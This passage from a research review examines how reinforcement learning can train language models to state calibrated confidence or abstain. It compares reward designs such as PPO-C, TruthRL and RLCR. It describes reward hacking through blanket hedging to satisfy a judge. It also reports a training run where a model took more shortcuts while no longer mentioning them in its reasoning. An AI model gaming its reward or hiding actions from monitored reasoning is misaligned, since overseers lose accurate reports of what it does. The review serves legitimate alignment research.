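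RL-ARC's extra penalties also stop its reward from being a proper scoring rule. If both penalties have a weight of 0.5, a model with a 60% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating about 54% confidence. This incentive to be cautious may partly explain why the method works, since models trained for accuracy tend to be overconfident.

### Correcting a reward model's preference for confidence

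These methods need an answer key, which most requests to an assistant don't have. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, instead tried to correct the reward model used in RLHF. They added random confidence scores to responses from RewardBench, a test set that pairs better responses with worse ones. The reward models consistently favoured a response with a confidence score of 7 to 10 over the same response with a score of 0 to 3, even when it was the worse of its pair.

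Fein and colleagues later deleted such preferences from reward models without training a dialogue model on the result. Leng and colleagues did train dialogue models, using two corrections. The first, PPO-M, trains the reward model to favour high confidence on the better response in a pair and low confidence on the worse one. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores:

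adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − running average of r) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the response without its confidence statement, and s is the stated confidence. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward if the response scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 if it scores one point below.

When Llama 3 8B answered questions directly, without writing out its working, PPO-M and PPO-C both gave lower calibration error than ordinary RLHF on all six datasets. On CommonsenseQA, the error fell from 0.17 to 0.12 with PPO-M and 0.05 with PPO-C, while accuracy stayed at 76–77%. But on school maths problems, the model was right only about one time in ten, and both versions still had calibration errors of at least 0.80.

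Stated confidence also didn't become more informative as its errors fell. On CommonsenseQA, the PPO-C model gave a right answer a higher confidence score than a wrong one 58% of the time, the same as after ordinary RLHF. It had mostly learned to state lower confidence overall.

Scoring-rule theory helps explain this. PPO-C's adjusted reward changes linearly with stated confidence, so the model always does best by stating 0% or 100%, depending on whether it expects its response to be above average. PPO-M only encourages high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. Neither method gives the model a reason to state 60% confidence when it has a 60% chance of being right.

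When Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested the two corrections on trivia, calibration improved little or not at all, and accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the original model's. Their own method had the advantage of training on the right answers to similar questions, but that wouldn't explain why the corrections failed to improve on the original model.

Leng and colleagues also say that ordinary RLHF worsened calibration, but their figures are mixed. For Llama, calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons with the fine-tuned model, while for Mistral it mostly rose slightly. They make a strong case that reward models favour stated confidence, but a weaker one that this preference made the trained models less well calibrated.

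### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

A simpler approach is to score abstention between a wrong answer and a right one. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Ordinary marking gives errors and abstentions the same score of 0, so the model learns nothing from a group of responses containing only those. With the penalty for errors, the abstentions score above the group's average, and training reinforces them.

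During training, abstention rose in groups with no right answer and fell in groups with at least one, so the model didn't just learn to abstain more everywhere.

*TIAR* (2026) points out that with a one-point penalty for errors, abstaining scores better on average than answering whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. A model that starts with little knowledge may therefore learn to abstain on almost everything. *KARL* (2026) reports such an "abstention collapse". Once every response in a group is an abstention, they all score the same and learning stops, so the model keeps abstaining even if it has become able to answer.

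Some researchers therefore make the reward for abstaining depend on how likely the model is to answer the question correctly. In *TIAR*, the reward is 1 when all the model's attempts at the question fail, and it falls to −1 when they all succeed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, first estimates the chance of success using a version of the model that never abstains. A right answer then earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns 1 minus the estimated chance, with an adjustment if the model abstains too much or too little overall.

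Without that adjustment, abstaining still has the higher expected reward only when the chance of success is below 50% under both schemes. For a question with a 30% chance of success, *TIAR* gives 0.4 for abstaining and −0.4 on average for attempting, while *TruthRL* gives 0 and −0.4. The larger difference may make learning easier, but it doesn't change which choice is better. A developer who wants a medical assistant to answer only when it is at least 90% sure would need different reward values.

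*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes furthest in rewarding admissions of uncertainty, giving them 1 point, the same as a right answer, and giving wrong answers 0. A model could get a perfect score by never answering, but after training, Qwen3-8B abstained on only 55% of the factual questions in PopQA and 28% of the hard science questions in GPQA.

According to the paper, this happens because the easiest way to raise the reward is to change the model as little as possible. Suppose that for one question the starting model is right 80% of the time, wrong 15% and abstains 5%. Under strong optimisation, the best solution to the RLHF objective removes the wrong answers and keeps the other two in proportion, giving about 94% right answers and 6% abstentions. If the starting model is instead right 2% of the time, wrong 93% and abstains 5%, the result is about 29% right answers and 71% abstentions.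 The trained model therefore abstains more on questions the starting model usually got wrong, even though the reward doesn't require this.

Rewarding abstention works only if the starting model sometimes abstains. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* found that careful fine-tuning on examples of abstention before reinforcement learning can help a model abstain on more of the questions that call for it. Shi and colleagues solved a related problem by adding unanswerable questions to the training data, but their reward did not encourage abstention on hard questions that have an answer.

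### Hedging to please a judge

When a judge punishes false claims, a model can score well by hedging everything. Suppose a judge gives 1 point for a true claim and −1 for a false one, but 0 for a false claim that begins with "possibly". If a claim has probability p of being true, it earns 2p − 1 on average when stated plainly and p when hedged, so hedging earns more unless the claim is certain to be true.

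*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) treats unnecessary hedging as a form of reward hacking. The study trained a model to write long descriptions of images. A second model judged each description by comparing it with a reference, checking every difference against the image and counting the errors. The judge was told to count "possibly red" as an error if the image clearly showed the colour, but to allow it if the image was unclear.

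A program also penalises repeated hedging. It counts phrases such as "might be", "seems" and "hard to tell", and allows one for every 90 words. Each extra hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.90. A 200-word description with seven hedges is five over the limit, so it keeps about 61% of its reward. The program doesn't check whether the image is unclear, so it can also penalise honest doubt.

Punishing errors can make a model say less as well as hedge more. When the judge gave each description a single overall score, the model learned to write shorter descriptions with fewer false claims but more missing facts. Penalizing serious errors more heavily had a similar effect. Descriptions averaged 2.18 false claims and 0.49 missing facts when all errors had equal weight, compared with 1.32 and 0.92 when serious errors had the heaviest penalties.

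A penalty on hedging phrases could also remove the phrases without making the model more certain. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google reports that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Training a model's statements about itself therefore does not necessarily change its behavior.

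Proper scoring rules discourage needless hedging without counting words. Under RLCR, a model with a 95% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.90 if it states 95% confidence, but only 0.78 if it states 60%. The reward can be calculated this way because the model states its confidence as a number and its answer can be checked against a key. A judge reading "possibly" has to decide how much doubt the word expresses and whether that much doubt was justified.

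### From percentages to ordinary wording

The "other tasks" in these experiments are mostly more sets of questions with known answers, and the researchers usually asked the model for its confidence. A model could learn to give an accurate number when asked and still answer ordinary questions without expressing uncertainty, as before.

Some results suggest the skill can transfer to other formats. Bani-Harouni and colleagues took a model trained to rate one answer per question and tested it on questions with several answers. Its calibration error was 0.18, compared with 0.53 for the original model and 0.11 for one trained on that task. A developer could also translate the confidence ratings into words. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so accurate ratings would be a useful starting point.

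Training can also target the wording itself. Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe an earlier method, LACIE, which simulates a conversation between a speaker and a listener. The speaker's reward depends on how confident it sounds to the listener, so tone and phrasing count as well as numbers. For longer texts, Tan and colleagues describe a method that attaches a confidence score to each sentence. It applies the logarithmic rule according to whether a judge considers the sentence factually correct, so any errors the judge makes would affect the reward.

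Open conversation also includes requests that nobody can answer correctly without more information. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should then say confidently that information is missing or guess with very low confidence. RLCR rewards the guess slightly more if the answer key contains only the original answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right can earn 0.04 on average, while a reply that points out the missing information counts as wrong and can earn at most 0. A clarifying question would also count as wrong, even if the user could have supplied the missing detail.

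Researchers could test whether the training carries over to ordinary requests by giving these models such requests before and after training, with no instruction to mention confidence. If it does, the models should hedge more on false claims but not on true ones. Later preference training might undo the gain, since raters tend to give hedged replies lower ratings. The test would therefore be most informative on an assistant that has completed all its training.
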